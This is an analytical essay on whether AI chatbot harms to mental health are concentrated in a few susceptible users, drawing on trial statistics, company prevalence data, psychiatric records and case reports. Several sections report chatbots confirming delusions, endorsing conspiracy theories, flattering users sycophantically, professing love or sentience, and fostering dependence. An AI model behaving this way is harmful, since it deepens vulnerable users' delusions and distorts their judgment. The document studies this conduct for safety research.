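It may be feasible to include people at higher risk in trials. Jaroszewski and colleagues studied 80 adults in a trial of a smartphone treatment for body dysmorphic disorder, in which people are distressed by perceived flaws in their appearance. The trial excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts in the past month but admitted people with an earlier history. Ten percent of participants had previously attempted suicide. Participants answered weekly questions, and a clinician called anyone whose answers raised concern. No one reported an attempt during the trial.

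Surveys can reach people whom trials exclude. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) recruited people who had used a chatbot for emotional support and who, in the past year, had experienced suicidal thoughts, self-harm, emergency psychiatric care or symptoms of a diagnosed condition. A survey like this can record how they use chatbots and what they think of the results, but without a comparison group it can't estimate the missing term in the formula.

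### Harms too rare for a trial to catch

Observing no suicide attempts among 80 people is weak evidence of safety, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as nearly 4 percent. If each person independently has a probability p of being harmed, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives a p of roughly 3/n, which is the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate when no cases are observed. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

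If none of the 981 participants in a trial had a breakdown, the true rate over the same length of time could still be about 0.3 percent, or 300,000 people among 100 million users. In the selection example, where 0.060 percent of new users break down in the first month, a one-month trial of 981 people would have no breakdowns 56 percent of the time. About ten participants would belong to the susceptible 1 percent. If none of those ten broke down, the risk among susceptible users could still be 26 percent.

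These are upper limits, and when a trial finds no cases, the true rate could be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that, in drug safety, the rule can overstate the frequency of some unobserved side effects. How much reassurance a trial with no cases offers depends on how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked.

A rare harm is also hard to detect when a trial measures average wellbeing. In the example of the ten users in 1,000 who each lose 50 points, the average loss is half a point. If wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial would need about 25,000 people in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that loss at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 500 in each arm, the estimate would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, more than twice the effect.

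Self-selected, unverified reports of harm can't show how common a harm is or whether the chatbot caused it. For this reason, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which analyzes 185 accounts from people who reported harm to themselves or to someone close to them, presents its results as a preliminary signal.

### Gains that cancel losses

Suppose that, of 1,000 users, 500 gain two points of wellbeing each, 20 lose 50 points each and the rest are unaffected. The total and average effects are both zero. The average is enough for someone who cares only about total wellbeing, but someone who thinks that small gains to many people do not make up for severe harm to a few also needs to know how many users gained or lost, and by how much.

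*What's the Harm?* shows that researchers can sometimes recover part of what cancels by recording who the participants are. Suppose that half of people are well at the end of a year, with or without an assistant. The share harmed could then be anything from 0 to 50 percent. Now suppose that half of the participants live alone, and that the results differ between the two groups:

| Participants | Well without the assistant | Well with it | Share harmed |
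|---|---|---|---|
| Living alone | 50% | 30% | 20% to 50% |
| Living with others | 50% | 70% | 0% to 30% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 10% to 40% |

The share of people living alone who are well fell by 20 percentage points, so at least 20 percent of them must have been harmed. A harmed person is one who would be well without the assistant but is unwell with it. Among those living with others, only 30 percent are unwell with it, so no more than 30 percent can have been harmed. The overall average effect is zero, even though the assistant must have harmed at least one person in ten.

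Studies of social media have found mixtures of this kind. *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020) surveyed adolescents six times a day for a week. After passive use, 46 percent tended to feel better, 10 percent felt worse and 44 percent felt no different. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, a 100-day study, found that 64.3 percent of adolescents had lower wellbeing on days of heavier use and 11.3 percent had higher wellbeing. The most common response differed between the studies, perhaps because they measured different kinds of use over different periods. Both report associations within each person, which other events in an adolescent's day could partly explain.

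### How users differ from a dying population

Frailty theory assumes that people leave the group when the event happens to them, as they do when they die, but people harmed by an assistant may recover and keep using it. If breakdowns in the selection example didn't end anyone's use, the monthly rate would stay at 0.060 percent. If people stopped for three months and then came back as susceptible as before, the rate would settle at about 0.053 percent. Selection is then almost negligible, and the average rate is a good guide to the future.

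The frailty formulas still work for first events, such as a first breakdown, because each person can have only one. They can also apply when people recover but are no longer at risk. *Depletion-of-susceptibles bias in influenza vaccine waning studies* finds that a flu vaccine's protection can seem to fade, even in a randomized trial, because susceptible people in the unvaccinated arm catch flu sooner and are then no longer at risk.

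With repeated episodes, it is harder to tell whether an episode changes a person's risk. *Familial Risk Factors in Relation to Recurrent Depression* contrasts two accounts of depression. In the "scar" model, an episode makes another more likely. In the "liability" model, the person had a raised risk all along, as frailty theory assumes. A higher relapse rate among people with more past episodes fits both models. Suppose that episodes don't change anyone's risk and that frailty is gamma-distributed with g = 4, as in the earlier examples. A person who has had one episode still has, on average, five times the risk of someone observed for equally long who has had none. Someone who has had two episodes in that time has 1.8 times the expected risk of someone who has had one.

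The clinical evidence does not settle how risk changes with each earlier episode of illness. *The influence of life events on first and recurrent admissions* finds that, in bipolar disorder, the risk of hospital admission rises with each earlier admission. *Risk factors for relapse and recurrence of depression in adults* judges the evidence inconclusive on whether each episode of depression raises the risk of another. The only study it found that counted episodes individually showed each one adding less risk than the one before.

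New users also keep arriving, which doesn't happen in a cohort of people born in the same year. Suppose another 5 percent of users leave each month for unrelated reasons, and newcomers, 1 percent of them susceptible, replace everyone who leaves. The breakdown rate then settles at about 0.036 percent instead of continuing to fall. It would be higher in a fast-growing service, where a larger share of users is new, and would drop when growth slowed. A company could mistake that drop for a safety improvement. Selection still occurs within each month's intake, and the company could see it by tracking each intake separately.

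Susceptibility may also change from month to month. The bipolar study found that stressful life events raise the risk of both first and repeat admissions, even after the researchers excluded events that the illness might have caused. *Changing or stable?* (Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues, 2024) measured how social media use related to the wellbeing, self-esteem and friendships of 297 adolescents in two three-week periods, six months apart. The effects on individuals in the first period correlated only weakly with those in the second (0.05 to 0.25). Errors in estimating each person's effect would lower these correlations, and a Covid lockdown fell between the two periods, so susceptibility may normally be more stable than these figures suggest.

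Selection weakens as susceptibility changes more often. If everyone had a new 1 percent chance of being susceptible each month, the breakdown rate would stay at 0.060 percent, because the people who remained would be no more robust than those who had left. The average would then be a fair summary of each person's risk over a long period, but not of their risk in a month when they were susceptible.

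When susceptible users can recover, lowering their risk also lowers the long-run breakdown rate. In Vaupel and Yashin's two-state model, by contrast, frail people never recover, and lowering their risk leaves the long-run rate unchanged. Suppose that each month 0.2 percent of robust users become susceptible and 20 percent of susceptible users recover, with the same breakdown risks as before, 5 percent for susceptible users and 0.01 percent for robust users. Halving the risk to susceptible users then cuts the long-run rate from about 0.050 percent a month to about 0.032 percent, a fall of more than a third. Without recovery, the rate would be 0.21 percent both before and after the change. The model's argument for preventing frailty rather than protecting people who are already frail therefore does not apply to users who recover.

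Finally, the assistant might make someone more susceptible. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a commentary, argues that chatbots that flatter and agree with users may weaken their ability to correct their own mistakes, and so keep users returning. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe a similar loop, in which an assistant learns which explanations a user accepts and then offers more of them. They present this as a hypothesis to test, and there is little direct evidence for it so far.

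If the hypothesis is right, individual risk would rise while selection pushed the observed rate down, and the two could offset each other. Suppose that a million users include 10,000 who are susceptible, and that 500 of those break down and leave every month. The monthly number of cases stays constant, but the risk to each remaining susceptible user climbs from 5 percent in the first month to 12.5 percent in the thirteenth, when only 4,000 are left. The frailty formulas fail here because they assume that a person's frailty does not depend on exposure. An observer who inferred individual risk from the group's rate could wrongly conclude that each user's risk was steady, whereas the same mistake in the selection example would suggest that each user was becoming safer. A randomized trial would include the added susceptibility in its average effect if it lasted long enough for the change to happen.

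### Subgroups found by chance

Researchers who distrust averages may search their data for a harmed group and find one that isn't real. *Current misconception 3* describes how researchers deliberately demonstrated this in ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in more than 17,000 heart attack patients. Overall, 804 patients given aspirin died within a month, compared with 1,016 given a placebo. When the researchers divided patients by astrological sign, aspirin seemed to halve the death rate among Capricorns but seemed useless for patients born under Libra or Gemini, with 150 deaths on aspirin and 147 on placebo.

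*Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)* recommends testing whether chance could explain the difference between subgroups, instead of checking each one for a significant effect. This interaction test is the right one, but it would not have been enough here. A rough calculation from the death counts, comparing Libra and Gemini with the other ten signs, gives a p-value of about 0.02, below the usual threshold of 0.05. That p-value is misleading because the researchers singled out those two signs after seeing the results for all twelve. Someone who runs 20 independent tests where no real differences exist has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05.

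A false subgroup finding can do lasting damage. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial which suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had recently had a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The trial included only 179 women. American regulators still approved aspirin for this purpose only in men, and did not extend the approval to women until 1998. If a regulator restricted an AI assistant for some group on equally thin evidence, people in that group could be deprived of a useful product for years.

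Failing to find a difference between groups is also weak evidence that none exists. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing app, found no significant variation in the app's effect by demographics or initial mental health after correcting for the number of tests. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) divided chatbot users into vulnerable and non-vulnerable groups by measures such as loneliness and self-esteem, and the vulnerable group did not report greater social effects. Averaging over groups this broad can hide harm concentrated in a few people. If a "vulnerable" group contained half the participants, including all of the 1 percent who were highly susceptible, 98 percent of the group would still not be highly susceptible.

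Bi and colleagues recommend partial pooling, which pulls each subgroup's estimate toward the overall average, and does so more strongly when the subgroup has less data. Suppose a small group appears to lose 10 points more than average, with a standard error of 5 points, and true differences between such groups typically have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The pooled estimate gives the group's own data a weight of 2.5² / (2.5² + 5²), or 0.2, so the estimated extra loss is 2 points. This guards against mistaking chance differences, such as those between astrological signs, for real ones. But if the group really does lose 10 points more, the pooled estimate is 8 points too low, and researchers need to recruit more people from that group to bring it closer to the true value.

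## How unevenly is apparent harm spread among users of deployed assistants?

OpenAI and Anthropic can search ChatGPT and Claude conversations from far more people than any trial could recruit, so they can count signs of distress too rare for a trial of 1,000 people to pick up reliably. Psychiatric services can count the patients whose notes mention a chatbot. In these counts, the most serious signs appear in well under 1 percent of users, conversations or patients, but the counts don't show how many of those people would have been just as ill without an assistant.

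### Signs of distress in a week of ChatGPT use

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common three signs were among everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week, and among all their messages:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
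| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, when OpenAI released these estimates. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the same user counts for the first two signs. The last column applies the 2025 rates to the more than one billion weekly users that OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports by September 2026, though the rates may have changed since 2025.

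The suicide figure for users covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. Some users showed more than one sign, so the share with at least one is between 0.15 and 0.37 percent. OpenAI calls the estimates initial and warns that they may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. It also tolerates some false alarms to catch more real cases.

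On average, the people flagged for psychosis or mania each sent only a few of the messages that led to the flag. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a narrative review, reports that ChatGPT received about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. If 0.01 percent of those came from 560,000 people, each person sent about three. Rounding in OpenAI's percentages alone could put the true figure anywhere from about one and a half to five. An average of three could also mean that most people sent one such message and a few sent hundreds.

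A weekly rate doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same users showed suicidal planning or intent every week, the yearly share would equal the weekly share of 0.15 percent. If every user had the same independent chance each week, 7.5 percent would show it at least once in a year. In the first case, a company could try to find and protect a small, stable group, while in the second, almost anyone might need help at some point. OpenAI could distinguish these cases by checking how often the same accounts recur.

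Definitions can matter even more. The medical reference service epocrates reports an assessment that applied two definitions of a mental health conversation to 620,699 publicly available ChatGPT conversations. Only 0.21 percent qualified when the definition required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem, compared with 4.90 percent when any mental health content was enough. The rates differed 23-fold even though the same classifier scored the same conversations both times. Users who make their conversations public are unlikely to be typical, but the gap is a reason not to read much into small differences between companies' rates.

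### Comparison with the general population

Some people are psychotic, manic or suicidal in any given week, whether or not they use an assistant. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 in 300 people (0.33 percent) has schizophrenia, nearly five times the share of ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The comparison is loose, since many people with schizophrenia have no acute symptoms in a given week, and OpenAI's category includes mania and other kinds of psychosis.

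The US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health finds that about 5 percent of adults seriously consider suicide in a year and about 1.4 percent make a plan. If each person who made a plan showed signs of it in five or six weeks of the year, about 0.15 percent of adults would show them in an average week, the same as OpenAI's figure. Nobody knows the right number of weeks, and the survey covers only the US, while ChatGPT has users all over the world. Still, OpenAI's rates are no higher than one might expect if ChatGPT's users were a cross-section of the public and it had no effect on them.

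This is weak evidence that ChatGPT is harmless. OpenAI can count only people who reveal their condition in a conversation, and many people who are ill don't do so or don't use ChatGPT at all. Even if ChatGPT had brought on the symptoms of 60,000 of the 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, the overall rate would still be far below the prevalence of schizophrenia. ChatGPT could also harm people without adding to the count, by prolonging an existing episode. On the other hand, the count includes people whom a conversation calmed or persuaded to see a doctor, so it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

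Heightened attachment has no obvious background rate, because nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it. In that sense the assistant is clearly involved in all 1.2 million cases, but that doesn't establish that the attachment is harmful. OpenAI's definition refers to possible signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which a classifier has to infer from what the user types. If a lonely person talks to ChatGPT every evening, their messages may not show whether they gave up friends to do so or had none to begin with.

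### Emotional cues among heavy voice users

OpenAI's weekly figures don't follow individual users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) followed individuals who spoke to ChatGPT in Advanced Voice Mode. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automated classifiers, with no human reading the text, to check more than 3 million conversations for 25 emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness, a user seeking support, or ChatGPT calling the user by a pet name.

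Each day, the researchers identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode. Anyone who made this list even once counted as a "power user" for the rest of the study. A random sample of other voice users served as a comparison. Power users triggered every classifier more often, and some classifiers more than twice as often. The two groups' survey answers differed less. Among 4,076 respondents, power users were only slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not.

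Phang and colleagues looked at the roughly 6,000 power users who held more than 80 percent of their conversations in English. For each classifier, they ranked these users by the share of their conversations that triggered it. For most classifiers, more than half of the users triggered it in less than 1 percent of their conversations, if at all. The rate rose steeply among the top tenth of users, passing 50 percent for a few.

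The ranking gives each user's own rate, and the highest-ranked tenth's share of all cues depends on how far their rates exceed everyone else's. If all users had the same number of conversations, and nine-tenths of them triggered a classifier in 1 percent of their conversations while the remaining tenth did so in 30 percent, that tenth would account for 77 percent of the flagged conversations. But the researchers ranked users separately for each classifier. The tenth with the most pet names may not be the tenth with the most signs of loneliness, so more than a tenth of users could rank near the top on at least one classifier.

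These differences seem to last. Among power users with at least 14 days of use, most people's rates stayed flat or fell over the study, while a small group's rose. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT's behavior or events in those users' lives caused the rises.

The denominator here is a few thousand very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, whom the researchers selected because they expected heavy use and emotional use to go together. Most people type to ChatGPT, and in a preliminary check of 398,707 other conversations, most classifiers were triggered three to ten times as often in voice as in text. Emotional cues might therefore be even more concentrated among ChatGPT's users as a whole, but the study didn't measure that. A cue is also not in itself a harm, since a pet name, for example, may please the user and have no other effect. The researchers measured changes in wellbeing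 over time only in a separate trial run alongside this analysis.

### Severe conversations on Claude

Anthropic's study looks for something closer to harm. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service, from December 12 to 19, 2025. They were interested in "disempowerment", by which they mean that a person's beliefs become inaccurate, or that the person's value judgments or actions stop reflecting their own values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for this to happen. They distinguished three kinds:

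- **Reality distortion**, which is severe if the assistant confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.
- **Value judgment distortion**, which is severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant.
- **Action distortion**, which is severe if the user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life.

One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe reality distortion was the most common of the three severe ratings, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. The rates for the other two were also between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 percent would be 76,000.

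On a four-level scale, the model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time. The severe rate could still be considerably inflated, because severe ratings are rare and a model that sometimes rated moderate cases as severe could pass this check. The initial screening biases the rates downward, since it missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have been rated moderate or severe.

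The rates varied widely by topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5 percent for society and culture and for health and wellness. The rate was under 1 percent for software development, which made up roughly 40 percent of all conversations. Claude's overall rate is therefore low partly because so many people use it to write code, and it would rise if they left, even if Claude behaved exactly as before.

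Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors" that they expected to make disempowerment more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe distortion generally became more common as each factor became more severe. This correlation is the study's main evidence that risk is concentrated in certain users or situations. Some of it may come from topic, since people in a crisis are more likely to ask about relationships than about software. The same model also rated both the factors and the distortion from the same transcript, so signs of trouble in a conversation could have raised both ratings.

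Severe vulnerability is much more common than severe reality distortion. Even if every conversation with severe distortion had involved a severely vulnerable user, at least three-quarters of the conversations with severely vulnerable users would have had no severe distortion. Counting vulnerable users as harmed would therefore overstate this kind of harm several times over. Most conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability also contained no explicit sign of self-harm.

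The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. Users had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it in 0.048 percent of conversations, and had taken an action that seemed out of line with their values in 0.018 percent. Some users ended relationships over conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others sent a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably a lower bound, because many people never return to the conversation to report what happened. The assistant's involvement is easiest to see in these cases, though a person who already believed in a conspiracy might have ended the relationship anyway.

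All of these rates are calculated per conversation. The 1,140 conversations with severe reality distortion could have come from 1,140 people, or from 100 people who each had about eleven that week. The study therefore shows that severe distortion occurred in a small share of conversations, but not how unevenly it was spread among users.

To track changes over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe distortion became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. But users choose whether to leave a rating, and those who did so in 2025 may have been more vulnerable, or more willing to confide in Claude, than those who did so in 2024.

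### Psychiatric records

Clinical notes have an advantage over chat logs because a professional has examined the patient. Psychiatrists at Aarhus University searched notes from the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services, which serve a population of about 1.4 million. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, they wanted to find out whether a problem known from news stories was appearing in medical care. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings in the notes of 53,974 patients from September 2022 to June 2025.

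It found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read them and agreed that 38 patients' notes were compatible with a chatbot having contributed to their symptoms. Eleven of these cases involved delusions, six suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five eating disorders. Each of the other categories, which included mania and obsessions, had fewer than five cases. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might have helped their mental health, for instance to learn about their illness or feel less lonely.

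The 38 patients are 0.07 percent of the total, which matches OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania only by coincidence. OpenAI's figure is a share of everyone who used ChatGPT in one week, while the Danish figure is a share of everyone who had contact with a psychiatric service over nearly three years, including people who never used a chatbot. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients at a German clinic, notes that there are few estimates of how many psychiatric patients use chatbots for their mental health. If a quarter of the Danish patients used a chatbot, the rate among users would be 0.28 percent.

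Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the true number of cases could be much higher. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the psychiatrists, told Healthcare in Europe that the study shows only "the tip of the iceberg". He also thinks part of the rise in such notes over time reflects greater staff awareness. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he advises people with severe mental illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious with chatbots. His advice may be sensible, but the study doesn't establish that chatbots made any of the 38 patients worse. The researchers point out that nobody knows how these patients would have fared without one.

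A larger study from 2026, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care and found 73 whose notes described relevant use of AI. The researchers classified 28 of them as having "AI psychosis", another 28 as having psychotic symptoms with AI-related content, and 17 as neutral. The first group is 0.013 percent of all patients, close to the 0.020 percent for delusions among the Danish patients. The raters agreed on 86 percent of classifications, so slightly different judgments could have changed the count of 28 by several patients.

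Of those 28 patients, 19 were men, and the median age was 27.5, compared with 36.5 for the patients whose symptoms merely had AI-related content. Young men may be more susceptible, or they may just use chatbots more. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model may have contributed, but the number of ChatGPT users was also growing quickly.

### Case reports and chat logs

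Individual cases give far more detail about what happened, but the detail often makes the cause less clear. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin attribute the episode itself to substance use, as their title indicates. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur, but she also had a fever, a racing heart and a week of total insomnia, so her doctors had to investigate physical causes too.

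In a third case, the illness came first. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. After six weeks of treatment he had improved little and had begun to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have kept his delusions going, but it can't have started them if the heavy use began afterwards. Someone who saw only his chat logs could easily have concluded that the chatbot had started them.

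A delusion about a chatbot is also poor evidence that the chatbot caused it. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that people with psychosis have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for more than a century. Without chatbots, some of today's patients would presumably have had delusions about satellites or websites. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that existing reports can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that it causes or worsens psychosis.

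Larger collections of cases don't include the total number of users the cases came from. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzed logs from people who said a chatbot had harmed them. In every participant's logs, the chatbot had professed romantic love or strong friendship and had misrepresented its sentience or abilities. The researchers did not check how often chatbots did the same with people who came to no harm. If chatbots did so with millions of users, the behavior would be of little help in identifying who is at risk.

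The AI Incident Database's *Vulnerable chatbot users* collects cases from news reports and lawsuits. One entry covers a single teenager's death and another covers OpenAI's disclosure about hundreds of thousands of users, so the number of entries is not the number of people involved.

These cases also become outdated quickly, because most of them involve models that companies have since replaced. In 2026, Transluce, an independent research organization, simulated conversations between AI models and users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of conversations, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o and two other models of its generation. *DelusionEval* (2026) replayed parts of real conversations from 18 people who reported delusional spirals and found that current chatbots still show the behaviors associated with these spirals. The problem has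 probably shrunk but not disappeared, so rates from 2025 may overstate how often a chatbot now confirms a delusion, though the number of users who arrive with delusions may not have changed.

### Rare events and unequal susceptibility

A rare event affects few people at a time, even if everyone is equally likely to have it. OpenAI reported that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The figure would be the same if every user had a 0.07 percent chance of showing them. Repeated episodes in the same users would be better evidence of unequal susceptibility, as would finding that similar use does more harm to some groups, such as people with a history of mania, than to others.

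Phang and colleagues come closest to showing repetition, since some of their users triggered the classifiers repeatedly while most hardly ever did. But that is a difference in exposure, and the analysis didn't measure whether the same use harmed some users more than others. Everyone in the psychiatric records was already a patient, so the records can't show that patients are more susceptible than other people. They very plausibly are, given what psychiatrists know about psychosis and mania, but the record studies assume this and don't test it.

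All of these counts miss harm that is too mild to leave a sign. Suppose that everyone with signs of psychosis or mania lost 50 points of wellbeing, as in the earlier examples, and that ChatGPT was entirely to blame. The average loss across all users would be 0.035 points. If every user also lost half a point because of ChatGPT, through slightly worse judgment or a few missed evenings with friends, the mild losses would add up to about 14 times as much as the severe ones, and a classifier built to detect crises would miss them. OpenAI's figures show that only a small share of users have severe, visible signs of distress in any one week, but it is still an assumption that those users bear most of the harm ChatGPT does.

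## Do studies that follow people find that some are affected much more than others?

Studies that follow people for days or weeks mostly find that AI assistants have small average effects on loneliness, mood and judgment. Some find larger effects in certain users, but the differences between users are modest or uncertain, and the users most affected aren't always the ones one would expect. Most of the studies are too small to detect severe harm that affects one user in a hundred.

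### Four weeks of daily conversations with ChatGPT

In the trial that accompanied OpenAI's analysis of heavy voice users, Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and told them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything at all, which made nine conditions. They measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, socializing with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it, both from 1 to 5.

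Across the nine conditions, participants ended the study slightly less lonely, but they also socialized slightly less (a coefficient of −0.02 for each change). Every group used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes.

The differences between conditions were small too. Among people who spent the same amount of time talking, those using voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than those using text. People assigned personal topics ended up lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own. These coefficients were all between 0.03 and 0.11, on scales three or four points wide. They are also less reliable than results from random assignment usually are, because the researchers adjusted for time, which the conditions affected. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day and people with text for 4.4, so a comparison at equal times may compare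 keen text users with less keen voice users.

The people who talked to ChatGPT longest each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it, socialized less, and showed more problematic use. The researchers controlled for each person's starting scores but did not randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT, so this finding is a correlation. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week could have become lonelier and used ChatGPT more as a result.

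*Living with AI Companions* found that Character.AI users who were still heavily engaged after about a year had slightly lower wellbeing. Their engagement at the start did not directly predict later wellbeing, and was linked to it only through engagement at follow-up. Because the researchers measured follow-up engagement and wellbeing at the same time, unhappiness could have led to the heavy use.

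Starting loneliness strongly predicted final loneliness in Fang and colleagues' trial, with a coefficient of 0.88. Someone who began one point lonelier than another participant finished, on average, 0.88 points lonelier. This mostly reflects the fact that lonely people tend to stay lonely for a month, and it is no evidence that ChatGPT harms them more. To test that, researchers add an interaction term to the regression:

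final score = a + b × condition + c × trait + d × (condition × trait)

The condition is 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient c shows how the trait predicts the outcome without the treatment. Only d measures susceptibility, because it shows how much the treatment's effect changes with each extra point of the trait.

Fang and colleagues estimated how some effects of the randomly assigned conditions differed between users. Among people who were already emotionally dependent on the chatbot, those with the engaging voice finished less dependent than those with text. But dependence was first measured after a week of use, by which time the assigned version could already have affected it. Among people who socialized little at the start, personal conversations led to slightly less socializing than open-ended ones.

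Exploratory analyses also found that people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier at the end of the study, and that people who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it. Neither result shows that the trait made people more susceptible to harm from the chatbot. The attachment-prone participants might have become lonelier even without ChatGPT. Participants rated their trust at the end of the study, so dependence could have produced the trust.

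*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a second analysis of the same trial, found that emotional support made up 43 percent of conversations among people assigned personal topics, compared with 10 percent among people who chose their topics freely. As the title indicates, people who choose such support may respond differently from people assigned to it.

### Trials in which some people went without

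In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, chosen at random, and blocked the services with a browser extension. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, about enough to move someone from the middle of the loneliness ranking past 4 percent of other people. That group also met more people face to face, but neither mood nor general wellbeing clearly changed. About 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the 14-day group, although an analysis that allowed for this gave similar results.

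If heavy use causes loneliness, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found no sign of this, with an interaction coefficient of 0.002 for daily time. But judging by the reported p-values, the true coefficient could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.09, and the lower end is nearly as large as the average effect.

The reduction in loneliness did vary with how long people had used ChatGPT (interaction coefficient −0.109). If the coefficient is per standard deviation of account age, people one standard deviation above the mean had about twice the average reduction, and people one standard deviation below it had almost none. The researchers suggest that an assistant may become part of people's routines with long use, so giving it up changes more in their lives. But long-standing users are also people who chose to stay, and they may have differed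 from other users from the start. Because the study tested two moderators, a p-value of 0.021 is only moderate evidence.

The participants' accounts also varied. When Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-day group how their social interactions had changed, about 42 percent of the answers described an improvement, 42 percent little or no change, and 9 percent a worse or mixed result. The participants could not know how the two weeks would have gone with ChatGPT.

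Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to affirm whatever the user thinks. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or had no assigned conversations. Those who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent no less time with other people.

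The researchers specified in advance that people with weak social ties, an agreeable personality or prior trust in AI advice might be more affected, but none of these characteristics changed the effect on any of the trial's primary outcomes. The result doesn't establish Ibrahim and colleagues' conclusion that sycophancy can affect even the median user, because the average would be the same if a tenth of people lost 1.9 points each and the rest lost nothing. The reported tests of these characteristics also don't directly cover satisfaction, because it wasn't a primary outcome.

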